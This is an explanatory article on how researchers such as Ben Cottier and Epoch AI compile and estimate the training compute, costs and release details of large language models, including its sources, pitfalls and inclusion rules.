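# How figures on the training compute and cost of large language models are collected: published sources, expert interviews and estimates

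## What does a database of training compute and costs record?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next, and by repeating that step it can write an essay or answer a question. It learns to do this by training on an enormous body of text, which takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Knowing how much computation and money went into a model helps people judge how capable it is likely to be and who could afford to make another, but developers often withhold these figures or publish only some of the information needed to estimate them.

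A typical database of training compute and costs has a row for each model and columns for its developer, release date, size, and the computation and money used to train it. Some figures come from published papers, others from conversations with experts, and many are the researcher's own calculations. Ben Cottier built one such database in 2022 at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. It covers models resembling GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in May 2020, and Cottier documented in unusual detail how he arrived at his numbers. The largest public database belongs to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, and covers more than 3,700 models.

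### Operations, chips and runs

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. GPT-3 has 175 billion. To train a model, a developer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and runs them through the network. At each position the model predicts the next token. The training software compares this prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve it. Making the prediction takes one pass through the network (the forward pass), and working out the adjustments takes a backward pass, which requires about twice as much arithmetic. The total arithmetic therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens processed. The number of tokens processed can differ from the size of the text collection, since a developer may use some text several times and only part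 of the rest. In training GPT-3, OpenAI went through one source dataset 3.4 times and through less than half of another.

Training compute is measured as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, about 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two units are easy to confuse in print. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an early and influential article, "FLOPs" means operations and "TFLOPS" means trillions of operations per second.

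Compute figures often need one of two conversions. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one step, a multiply-add, which some papers count as a single operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database, counts it as two FLOP because chip makers state their speeds that way. The paper on the image-recognition model ResNet gives 11.4 billion multiply-adds for one forward pass, which is 22.8 billion FLOP, so a reader who misses the conversion gets half the true total. The second conversion is for the petaFLOP/s-day, the work a machine does in one day at 10^15 FLOP/s. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the unit equals 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, and GPT-3 took about 3,600 of them. OpenAI's article rounds the unit to 10^20 FLOP, which doesn't matter for an order-of-magnitude estimate but adds 16% to any figure that a reader converts back. Neither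 OpenAI nor Epoch AI adjusts for numerical precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although it takes the chip less work.

Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying chip-hours (converted to seconds) by each chip's peak speed and by utilisation. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, so 128 chips running for two days make 6,144 chip-hours. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on average during training. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes, while the best machine-learning chip on the market in 2022, NVIDIA's A100, had 80 gigabytes of memory. A developer therefore has to spread the model over many chips, which spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for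 large runs.

These figures usually describe only the final training run, the one that produced the released model. They therefore leave out the compute developers use to try out settings on smaller models, test their code, and start runs that go wrong and are abandoned. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier estimated the compute cost of GPT-3's final run at $12 million and that of the whole project, including trial and error and preliminary experiments, at $49 million, about four times as much.

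Neither figure came from OpenAI, and Cottier gave each a 90% interval, $5 million to $33 million for the final run and $15 million to $130 million for the project. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. This is a degree of belief, which is weaker than a margin of error computed from repeated measurements, and nobody without access to OpenAI's accounts can check it. Epoch AI applies a coarser version of the idea to whole records, and according to its *Changelog* it has defined its labels by 90% intervals since June 2024. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Each label describes the least certain of three entries (training compute, parameters and dataset size) and does not cover cost.

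### Why people collect the figures

The oldest reason to keep such a database is to track trends. Training compute is an input to AI progress that is easier to measure than new ideas or the quality of data. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Cottier asked the narrower question of who could build a model like GPT-3, how long they took to catch up, and what held them back. Compute and cost bear on all three. The summary of his research states with 85% confidence that, in the two years after GPT-3's publication, only companies with a focus on machine learning and more than $10 million in capital had produced publicly known models of this kind, alone or with universities or state bodies. This claim relies on cost estimates for projects with unpublished budgets.

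Legislators have since written training compute thresholds into law. EU law singles out AI models at 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York set the threshold at 10^26, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). California's act has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The right threshold is still disputed. In late November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed cutoff of 10^25, saying that leading models are associated with roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes's *David Sacks Warns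 Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Developers know their own totals, so laws with compute thresholds can work without outside estimates. Outsiders need the estimates to judge where a threshold should be or whether a company has crossed it, and wide intervals make this harder. For example, if a database lists a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the label "Speculative", the interval runs from about 10^24 to nearly 10^27, which includes both the European and the Californian thresholds.

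### From fifteen systems to 3,731

OpenAI's 2018 article covered 15 systems that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail for an estimate. OpenAI counted operations where a paper allowed it, and otherwise worked from the number of chips and the training time. It confirmed most of the figures with the papers' authors and aimed to be right within a factor of 2 to 3. It found that training compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017. That is about 18 doublings in a little over five years, or one every 3.4 months. A later addendum extended the series back to 1959, where OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

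A larger sample gave a longer doubling time for training compute than the 3.4 months OpenAI had found. In 2021 Jaime Sevilla and two colleagues read hundreds of technical papers and compiled a spreadsheet of 139 systems, which they described in Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*. They recorded only parameters, since papers usually state these or give enough detail to derive them, and offered $5 for every mistake found or system added. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) then assembled training compute estimates for 123 systems, drawing partly on material from three other projects with their permission, and found that compute doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022. Another researcher, Alex Lyzhov, had meanwhile added seven newer models to OpenAI's list and concluded that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 took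 only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero.

Sevilla and colleagues attributed the disagreement to small samples and to fitting one line through two groups of models, ordinary ones and a few very large ones from big companies. They admitted that they had first sorted models into these groups by intuition. Their explanation is plausible, and it implies that the choice of which models to include can change a main result at least as much as an error in any single entry.

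The spreadsheet was called "Parameter, Compute and Data Trends". Cottier used it as his starting point in 2022, and Epoch AI's *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2022) later listed him as a contributor. That copy is now marked "deprecated" and points to Epoch AI's website. *Announcing Epoch's newly expanded Parameters, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (Rahman, Sevilla Molina and colleagues, 25 October 2023) reported that the collection had more than 700 notable models and that Epoch AI had added 170 compute estimates in the previous six months. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* counts 3,545 models as of 13 June 2026, and its *Records* gives the most recent total, 3,731.

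Most of those rows have gaps. The table shows some of the main fields, their values for Llama 2-70B (a language model that Meta released in July 2023 and documented better than most), and how many of the 3,731 models have an entry in each field.

| Field | What it holds | Llama 2-70B | Models with an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Adjustable numbers in the model | 70 billion | 2,377 (64%) |
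| Training compute | Total FLOP, fine-tuning included | 8.1 × 10^23 | 1,429 (38%) |
| Training hardware | Type of chip | NVIDIA A100 | 1,199 (32%) |
| Hardware quantity | Number of chips | 1,000 | 860 (23%) |
| Training time | Hours elapsed, as opposed to chip-hours | 1,728 | 558 (15%) |
| Training compute cost | Amortised hardware plus energy, in 2023 dollars | $1,102,561.19 | 225 (6%) |
| Utilisation | Share of peak speed that went into training | 0.42 | 63 (2%) |

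The Llama row mixes reported, estimated and derived figures. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for this model, and multiplying 1,000 chips by 1,728 hours gives a total within half a percent of that. The compute figure, 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, is an estimate that lies between two calculations in Epoch AI's notes on the record. One uses chip-hours and 40% utilisation to get 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and the other uses parameters and tokens to get 8.4 × 10^23. The utilisation entry, 0.4191975017 in full, is exactly 8.1 × 10^23 divided by the number of operations an A100 could do in 1,720,320 hours at its peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Somebody evidently derived it from the compute estimate, so it cannot confirm that estimate. The cost was calculated with a formula and is given to the cent, which is more precise than the inputs justify.

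Epoch AI's database has a column for the method behind each compute figure, and free-text notes show the arithmetic. Epoch AI defines training compute as pretraining (the first, broad stage of training) plus fine-tuning (later training on narrower material). The database also has a separate column for fine-tuning compute, so anyone who adds the two columns may count the fine-tuning twice.

### Cottier's diffusion database

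Cottier's database, "Diffusion trends for GPT-3-like models", is far smaller and has a different purpose. He uses "diffusion" to mean one organisation acquiring something that another already has, such as a trained model, a dataset or an algorithm. The organisation may download a published model, train its own copy, or reach a similar result through further research. He was interested in diffusion because its speed affects who leads in AI and how many rivals follow close behind. A GPT-3-like model is a dense model (one that uses its whole network for every token) trained to predict text using at least 10^23 FLOP. He used a priority rating to choose nine models to study in detail, including two that fell short of GPT-3.

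The fields fall into four groups:

- key information about the model and the project behind it, such as the organisations involved and the publication date;
- the release strategy and publicity, for example whether the developer let others download the model, and its reasons;
- the project's resources, such as training cost and any sponsor of the compute, together with whatever notably sped the work up or slowed it down;
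- other relevant information, such as the hardware.

A database row lists a model's compute and cost alongside facts about people and decisions. Epoch AI's table has columns for hardware and access, but none for why a developer withheld a model or who paid for its chips.

Cottier's introductory sheet to the database gives a rule for finding each cell's source. If a cell has a hyperlink, the link is its source. If it has none, the reader should assume that the data come from the row's main source, given in the "Link" column. Many cells also have a note, visible when the cursor rests on them, with the reasoning or the 90% interval. The rule saves a lot of work because one paper often supplies most of a row. However, when a cell has no link, the reader must check the main paper to find out whether the number comes from there or the link is simply missing.

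According to the same sheet, the database is a work in progress, most of its cells would still be empty when the project ended, and its sources "are not necessarily the most reliable sources available". Cottier had no firm plans to maintain it and asked for volunteers. The database is best read as a record of what one careful researcher could establish by late 2022.

His account of where the data came from is short. He acquired them, he wrote, "through a combination of" three things:

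- "Online sources";
- "Information from asking experts", by whom he meant developers of large language models, policy researchers inside AI labs, and AI governance researchers at other institutions;
- estimates, which he based on background information from both written sources and expert interviews, and on his own models of how large language model development works.

The list includes interviews both as a direct source of facts and as input to estimates. An expert's general remark about, say, how often training runs fail could thus affect the cost figure for a model that the expert never worked on. Cottier added that he had mostly failed to get relevant information from the developers of the nine models, except for some who worked on GPT-NeoX-20B, Gopher and BLOOM. He therefore described most of the data as "significantly uncertain", and some of his intervals span a factor of ten.

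## How does a researcher decide which models to include?

To choose his models, Cottier filtered the "Parameter, Compute and Data Trends" spreadsheet for those whose domain was "Language" and whose training compute exceeded 10^23 FLOP. He then checked by hand which of them were dense. Sparse models use only part of their network for each token, so they do less arithmetic than dense models of the same size and are hard to compare with GPT-3.

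The threshold is about a third of GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, although Cottier describes GPT-3-like models in the database's introductory sheet as having used compute "comparable to or greater than GPT-3". He admitted that the boundary was somewhat arbitrary, but defended compute as a stand-in for capability. He reasoned that developers try not to waste expensive compute, and that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern known as scaling laws. Test scores are also hard to compare fairly, especially between a model trained mostly on English and one trained mostly on Chinese. Finally, he argued that anyone can estimate training compute from basic facts such as the number of parameters and tokens, but this is true only if the developer publishes them.

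### Asking around

Filtering the spreadsheet finds only models already in it, so Cottier also relied on people, several of whom told him about other models or attempts. He asked Connor Leahy directly about others. Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, an independent research collective that set out to replicate GPT-3, and Cottier expected him to know about rival replication attempts, including any that never led to a paper.

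Leahy named two projects that Cottier had not known about. One was mGPT 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Sber, a majority state-owned Russian bank. Its developers reported that it performed about as well as a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The other was a 6.8-billion-parameter Japanese model, probably the work of one person. Cottier judged that neither replicated GPT-3. Both were already public, so Cottier learned of no hidden or abandoned project from the conversation. This is only weak evidence that none existed, since a company working in secret would have had little reason to tell Leahy.

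Cottier also went through a list of Chinese models that Ding and Xiao had compiled for a forthcoming paper, then stopped actively searching. Three of the thirteen GPT-3-like models he eventually counted came from Chinese developers.

### Nine case studies and a survey of thirteen

Cottier chose which models to study closely by rating candidates on how similar they were to GPT-3, whether their developers had meant to replicate it, and how much it seemed to have influenced them. He selected nine, seven of which met his definition of a GPT-3-like model. Those seven included GPT-3 itself, DeepMind's Gopher, Google's PaLM, Meta's OPT-175B, and BLOOM, from an international collaboration led by the company Hugging Face.

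The compute filter would have rejected PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, but Cottier kept them because they looked like the results of failed efforts to build a GPT-3-like model. Without them, his case studies would have covered only successes. PanGu-α, from Huawei and several Chinese partners, has 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. Its training compute works out at roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B has 20 billion parameters and took about 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

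He also surveyed every model he could find up to 1 September 2022 that might fit the definition and counted thirteen. In addition to the five just named, they were Chinchilla from DeepMind, LaMDA-PT from Google, Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and NVIDIA, Jurassic-1-Jumbo from the Israeli startup AI21 Labs, the Korean model HyperClova, and the Chinese models Yuan 1.0, ERNIE 3.0 Titan and GLM-130B. Six of the thirteen are not among the nine case studies, and he knew them less well. He spent about two hours on GLM-130B.

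Cottier based his claim about who had managed to build such models on the survey of thirteen, and his account of what sped developers up or slowed them down mainly on the nine cases. In the summary published by Rethink Priorities, he ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important accelerating factor. But he had chosen the cases partly for GPT-3's apparent influence on them, which biases the sample towards that answer. The ranking may still be right, but a sample chosen without that criterion would have tested it better.

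### The threshold needs an estimate first

A filter on training compute excludes any model with no compute figure in the dataset, however large the model was. It therefore includes only models whose developers published enough detail, or whose compute someone had already estimated.

Cottier's decision to include HyperClova depended on that earlier work. Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced the 204-billion-parameter model in May 2021. The Akronomicon, another public list of large models, gave its training compute as 630 petaFLOP/s-days, or about 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, without citing a source. At that figure the model fails Cottier's test. But someone recalculated the compute from the 560 billion tokens mentioned in Naver's press release. At six FLOP per parameter per token (two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass), the total is about 6.9 × 10^23. An extrapolation from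 a smaller HyperClova model gave about 6 × 10^23. Cottier cautiously settled on 5 × 10^23 and included the model. For ERNIE 3.0 Titan, from the Chinese company Baidu, he had no clear compute figure, but he inferred that the model belonged because the paper referred to requirements like GPT-3's.

Even a model with a compute estimate may fall on either side of the threshold. Cottier's 90% intervals for training compute generally ran from half to twice the central figure. For GPT-NeoX-20B, the interval is roughly 4.7 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with the threshold in the middle.

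In the survey, Cottier also left out models that seemed unlikely to reach the threshold, for instance because they had fewer than 20 billion parameters. This shortcut suited models trained the way GPT-3 was. But using the scaling laws DeepMind published in March 2022, he calculated that a model of about 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, should match GPT-3's prediction error. Training it would take 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the threshold, yet the shortcut would exclude it. He thought probably nobody outside DeepMind could have built such a model by May 2022, so he is unlikely to have missed many. Anyone repeating the survey on later models would need to drop the shortcut, and perhaps lower the threshold too, since developers can now reach GPT-3's level with less compute.

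### Epoch AI's rules

Epoch AI says it lists a model only if there is reliable documentation that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, the model learns from data, and somebody has actually trained it. Epoch AI does not require a compute figure. Staff then assign some of the listed models to narrower sets that suit different questions.

| Set | Rule | Does the bar move? | Is a compute figure needed? | Models |
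|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier's case studies | Resemblance to GPT-3, intent to replicate it, influence from it | No | No | 9 |
| Cottier's survey | Dense text predictors with at least 10^23 FLOP | No | An estimate or a judgement | 13 |
| Epoch AI, notable | Any one of several marks of importance | Partly | Only for the cost criterion | 1,128 |
| Epoch AI, frontier | Among the largest by training compute at release | Yes, upwards | Yes | 138 |
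| Epoch AI, large-scale | Over 10^23 FLOP, or possibly so | No | A suspicion is enough | 521 |

A model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art results, clear historical significance, or a high training cost. A high cost is one over $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. If the most expensive model cost $500 million, the threshold is $5 million. Staff can also add a model at their discretion if they think it is equally important. Llama 2-70B meets four of these criteria, and its estimated cost of $1.1 million is just above the minimum.

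These definitions have changed, so counts from different years may not be comparable. The *Epoch Database Guide*, an earlier manual for contributors, set the citation threshold at 1,000. Epoch AI now defines frontier models as the top 10 by training compute at release, but the field guide in which it counts 138 of them still uses the top 5, as did its earlier wording on large-scale models. The full table has also become more mixed. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), it includes models that staff came across while researching other subjects, such as AI for biology, so a plot of all 3,731 rows partly reflects Epoch AI's research interests.

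The large-scale set uses the same threshold as Cottier but handles missing compute figures better. Staff can tick a field called "Possibly over 1e23 FLOP" for a model that may have crossed the threshold, even if nobody can say by how much. Cottier made similar exceptions case by case, which is practical for thirteen models but less so for thousands.

Epoch AI and Cottier also date models differently. Epoch AI records when a developer published or announced a model, whereas Cottier ordered his survey by his estimate of when training finished. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 and published it in December 2021. Counting from GPT-3's publication in May 2020, DeepMind took 7 months to produce a better model by Cottier's dating and 19 months by Epoch AI's. Cottier's choice suits a study of how fast rivals catch up. Publication dates are easier to establish for thousands of models and don't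 require guessing when training ended.

The two databases also share sources beyond the spreadsheet that Cottier started from. The older Epoch AI guide names the Akronomicon and several other public lists as places where staff found models. If the same model appears in two of these lists, the compilers of one may have copied it from the other.

### Models that nobody lists

Cottier limited his claims to publicly known models. He thought it plausible that intelligence agencies had trained GPT-3-like models in secret, though he knew of no case. He also expected his method to favour diffusion through open publication, replication and follow-up research over theft, because groups that steal models do not publish papers about them.

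Some models also stay hidden for a time because developers delay publishing papers about them. Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper by nine. Other models are disclosed only as the basis for another model. In September 2021, Google researchers published a paper about FLAN, which they had made by fine-tuning a 137-billion-parameter model they called only "Base LM". They identified it as LaMDA-PT in a revision five months later.

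Abandoned projects are the hardest to find, and leaving them out makes success look more common and cheaper than it was. Cottier assumed success when he estimated what it would cost a typical developer to replicate GPT-3. He also pointed out that researchers see the organisations that paid for a large model but rarely those that considered it and decided against it. A researcher can therefore get some idea of what success required from thirteen finished models, but can learn very little about how often people tried and failed.

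### How blanks bend a trend line

In the Epoch database, 38% of models have a compute figure. Epoch AI does not report the share separately for notable or recent models. It is probably higher for notable models, since staff have more reason to work on them, but falling disclosure tends to lower it for recent models from leading developers. Readers can work out the share for a particular year by downloading the table and counting how many of that year's notable models have a compute figure.

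The share means little for frontier models because Epoch AI has to rank models by compute to pick them, which excludes any model without at least a rough estimate. If a developer publishes nothing about a very large model and nobody estimates its compute, a smaller model takes its place in the top 10.

Missing compute figures do little harm to a trend if they are missing at random, since the line is then fitted to fewer points. They can distort the trend when the chance of a figure being missing depends on a model's size and date. Suppose the largest model each year uses five times the compute of the previous year's, giving 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 units over five years. Researchers usually fit a straight line to the logarithms, which here recovers the fivefold growth. Now suppose that the last developer publishes nothing, and that the largest model with a known figure that year used a third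 as much, about 208 units. The fitted growth drops to about fourfold a year, and the doubling time lengthens from 5.2 to 6.0 months. Epoch AI's interactive chart shows only models that have an estimate, so a reader would see no sign of the gap.

Missing figures can also make growth look too fast. If researchers estimate figures for only the most impressive recent models, while small older models have figures because their papers gave enough detail, the average for recent years comes out too high.

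A fixed threshold also makes growth in training compute look slower than it is. In early years only the largest models exceed 10^23 FLOP, so their average is far above the average for all models. In later years many more models pass, and the two averages are closer. A line fitted only to models above the threshold therefore starts too high and rises too slowly. The large-scale set is good for counting how many models have crossed a threshold, but poor for measuring how fast typical training compute grows.

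Epoch AI's preference for the most compute-intensive version of a model family has a milder effect. It keeps a developer that releases six sizes at once from being counted six times, and it raises the points overall. It changes the slope only if such families become more or less common over time.

How reviewers check entries can also affect a trend. In its older guide, Epoch AI told reviewers to check whether a new model used much more or less compute than other models from the same year. This is a sensible way to catch a misplaced decimal point, but reviewers are less likely to notice a wrong figure close to the existing trend, so the data may look more regular than AI development was.

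## What can be taken directly from published sources?

Both databases start from what developers have published. If the developer stated every figure in a record, Epoch AI labels the record "Confident", because it sees little room for error. The label is reasonable, since misreadings of a published number rarely exceed the factor of 3 it allows. They do often reach a factor of 2, usually because the number is an accurate figure for something slightly different from what the column describes.

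### Papers and model cards

A technical paper usually provides more of the data for a model's entry than any other document. Some developers state the training compute directly. For example, Inspur, the Chinese company behind Yuan 1.0, reported 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days, or 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. More often, a paper gives only the figures needed to estimate compute, such as parameters, tokens and chip-hours, and the reader has to work out what each one covers.

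Meta's paper on Llama 2, for example, gives 3.3 million GPU-hours, which are chip-hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip most developers train on. This total covers the whole family of models, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. To estimate the training compute of the largest, Llama 2-70B, Epoch AI used only that model's share, about half. Using the total would have given 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly double Epoch AI's estimate.

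Utilisation is even easier to misread, because developers measure it in two ways. Google reported 57.8% for PaLM by the measure other papers used and 46.2% by a new one it proposed. Epoch AI therefore records the two measures in separate columns. "Model" utilisation counts only computations that went into the trained model, while "hardware" utilisation counts everything the chips did, including work that never affected the model. Epoch AI prefers model utilisation, which researchers need to convert chip-hours into training compute. Using PaLM's hardware figure instead would overstate its training compute by 25%.

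Model cards are short, standardised descriptions that developers publish with a model or attach to a paper. They are useful for dates, languages and intended uses, and sometimes for hardware. Cottier took the date on Gopher's card as the end of its training, so his figure of seven months for DeepMind to overtake GPT-3 depends on that reading. A date on a card can refer to a version or a release instead, so it is worth checking against the paper.

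### The OPT-175B logbook

A training logbook is the most detailed document a developer can publish, but few do. Meta built OPT-175B as a replication of GPT-3 and in May 2022 released its logbook along with the paper and code. The logbook contains 114 pages of notes by the engineers who took turns keeping the run going. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote in *OPT* that earlier publications had generally omitted such details. They hoped to show the gap between a theoretical cost, which assumes that nothing fails, and the cost of the whole development process.

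Over about two months, hardware faults led the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. The team estimated that the run also restarted automatically at least 70 times. At other times the model's prediction error rose sharply, and the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy, lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and continued.

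The OPT-175B paper reports that Meta used 992 A100 chips, that each reached "up to" 147 trillion FLOP/s, and that training took about two months. Multiplying these gives 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP for 56 days and 7.9 × 10^23 for 63. Meta's total was 4.30 × 10^23, according to *OPT-175B*, an online summary of the project's records. The chips therefore trained at the quoted speed for only a little over half of the period, and the summary gives the job's uptime as between 52% and 59%. *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), Meta AI's post announcing the model, omits the words "up to", so someone reading only the post might mistake the peak speed for an average. EleutherAI's researchers were clearer about GPT-NeoX-20B, reporting that they could "achieve and maintain" 117 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

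Meta's records also differ on basic facts. The run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which is 63 days, but Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, has said it took 56. The paper lists 992 chips and the project's closing note lists 1,024. The extra 32 may have been spares for machines that failed.

Even Meta's total of 4.30 × 10^23 FLOP for OPT-175B needs interpreting. Meta's text collection held about 180 billion tokens, but Zhang and colleagues planned the learning rate over 300 billion, so the run went through the text about 1.7 times. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, 300 billion tokens come to 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, well below Meta's figure. Mistaking the size of the collection for the length of the run would give only 1.9 × 10^23. The chips may have repeated the forward pass to save memory, a common technique that raises the count to eight FLOP per parameter per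 token and the total to 4.2 × 10^23. Work repeated after restarts could also have added to it. In either case Meta's total would include repeated arithmetic, and it would be wrong to conclude from it that OPT-175B took 40% more training compute than GPT-3.

The cloud provider can also be inferred, although Meta's engineers call it only "CSP" or "cloud" in the logbook. Meta published a second log, for its smaller comparison models, in which the same tools have "azure" in their names, and the online summary concludes that the chips were in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A researcher who knows the provider can look up its rental prices.

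### Counting people from an author list

When a paper lists contributions, researchers can count the people who worked on the model. Cottier used these lists to estimate the size of each model's "core team", the people directly involved in producing the result. He included those who tested the model on standard benchmarks but not those who tested it for bias or wrote about its wider effects.

Cottier put OPT-175B's core team at 11, and Zhang and colleagues list 11 different people under pre-training. Cottier's definition also seems to cover four people listed only under evaluation on standard language tasks, which would make 15. The paper's 19 authors thank nine more people for "helping to remove infrastructure blockers". Cottier's 90% interval for team size, generally plus or minus 50%, includes 15 but not 19. These counts don't include hours worked, so someone who ran one test counts as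 much as someone who spent a year on the project.

### Announcements, press releases and news

Companies often publish a post or press release months before a paper, or instead of one, and choose figures that show the model at its best. In its post, Meta AI puts OPT-175B's carbon footprint at one-seventh of GPT-3's, comparing 75 tons of CO2 with an outside estimate of 500 tons. Zhang and colleagues say in a footnote to the OPT paper that their total roughly doubles when they include downtime, smaller comparison models and ablations (experiments that remove or change one component at a time). Meta AI does warn in the post that most companies leave research and development out of their carbon figures, and that this work can take ten times the resources of the final run. It names no project where this happened, so the footnote is better evidence, though only for Meta.

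Announcements can also state things that are not yet true. When Tsinghua University announced GLM-130B in August 2022, it described the trained model as publicly available, but in mid-October Cottier found that people still had to apply for access.

Press releases in other languages are also harder to interpret. Cottier read Naver's Korean announcement of HyperClova through Google Translate and noted that his quotations came from the translation. From the phrase "introduced supercomputers in October last year" he inferred that training could have started in October 2020. But Naver might have bought, installed or begun using the machines that month, and the translation doesn't make clear which. Korean also groups large numbers by ten thousands instead of thousands, so misreading the unit changes a token count by a factor of ten or more.

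Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a safer method in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, their yearly scoring of how much AI companies disclose. A Chinese-speaking team member read the documents that Alibaba and DeepSeek had published only in Chinese.

Currency conversion can mislead in the same way. Cottier gave Naver's total assets in 2020 as about $13.1 billion to show that the company could easily afford such a model. He had converted the figure from won at the August 2022 exchange rate. At the late 2020 rate, it would have been nearly $16 billion. The error doesn't affect his point, but an error of that size would matter in a table of training costs.

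News reports mostly supply facts about money and hardware. Cottier used one for the $34.5 million that AI21 Labs had reportedly raised before it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo. The total raised over several years can differ from the money available when training starts, but the difference hardly matters for a condition as loose as "more than $10 million in capital". News reports are much weaker evidence when they are the only source. Epoch AI bases its compute figure for GPT-4 on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, and labels the figure "Speculative".

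### Figures from other people's lists

Copying figures from another database is quick, but it also copies any errors in them. Before Cottier could use the Akronomicon's figure for HyperClova, he had to find out its unit. An archived copy of the site gave the unit, and he confirmed it by comparing the site's entry for GPT-3 with the compute published elsewhere. Checking one known entry this way takes a minute and catches most mistakes about units.

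It cannot detect a wrong number, and the HyperClova figure was probably far too low. Cottier credited the two calculations that suggested this to another researcher and said he had not verified the second. These details are more useful to a reader than a bare figure, because someone copying his result into a third database could otherwise have counted both calculations as independently checked.

### Tracing a figure to its source

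Because of these traps, readers need to know where a figure came from. Epoch AI's database has a field for links to the best sources on each model, and 99% of records have an entry there. Staff are supposed to link to a paper, preprint or technical report, and to use an announcement or news article only if there is none. Only 45% of records have notes that show Epoch AI's reasoning. The chart on *AI Models*, the page that presents the database, marks "Speculative" models with a small question mark.

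The training compute figure for Llama 2-70B is easy to trace. The link leads to Meta's paper, and the note on training compute quotes the paper's sentence on GPU-hours. Readers can check the hours against the paper and see that the 40% utilisation is Epoch AI's assumption. If the note gave only the final figure, they couldn't tell what Meta had reported and what Epoch AI had assumed.

Cottier's cell-by-cell links are more precise than one set of links for a whole record, but they take far more work. Both kinds of link can fail if a company edits or deletes the linked page. Epoch AI updates its downloadable file every day, so anyone who quotes a number from it should record the date.

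### Using language models to collect data

Reading thousands of papers is slow, so Epoch AI uses a language model to fill in one field, the number format used in training. The format is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Chips run faster with shorter formats, so the format determines which peak speed to use in an estimate. Epoch AI tested the method on 192 models and found an error rate of 4%.

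A test of this size with about eight mistakes is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 2% to 8%. A mistake about the number format doesn't affect a compute estimate based on parameters and tokens, but it can change one based on hardware several-fold. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for one week on a single V100, an older NVIDIA chip. Its developers reported neither the number format nor whether they used the chip's tensor cores (circuits specialised for this kind of arithmetic), and Epoch AI estimates that this leaves a fourfold uncertainty. At 30% utilisation and the chip's fastest rate of 125 trillion FLOP/s, the week comes to 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. At a quarter of that speed, it comes to 5.7 × 10^18 FLOP.

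Wan and colleagues built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 and had it search for everything that six companies had disclosed on 100 topics, while human researchers searched the same kinds of source. On average, the agent found more than the humans on 13 topics per company and less on 8.

On compute, training data and other topics concerning what goes into a model, however, the agent missed information that the humans found on up to 8 topics per company, and it found more than they did on at most one. Wan and colleagues attributed this to the need to read a few long documents closely, whereas facts about a model's use are scattered over many pages. The agent also returned passages that looked relevant but were not, and spotting them often took an expert. Agents have improved greatly since Claude 4 came out in 2025, so they would probably miss less today, but they would still need to distinguish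 the GPU-hours used for a whole model family from those used for a single model.

Human readers are an imperfect standard too. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each topic and disagreed in 138 of 1,300 cases.

### Developers now publish less

OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on, which is enough to work out its training compute. It stopped publishing such figures in March 2023, when its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety.

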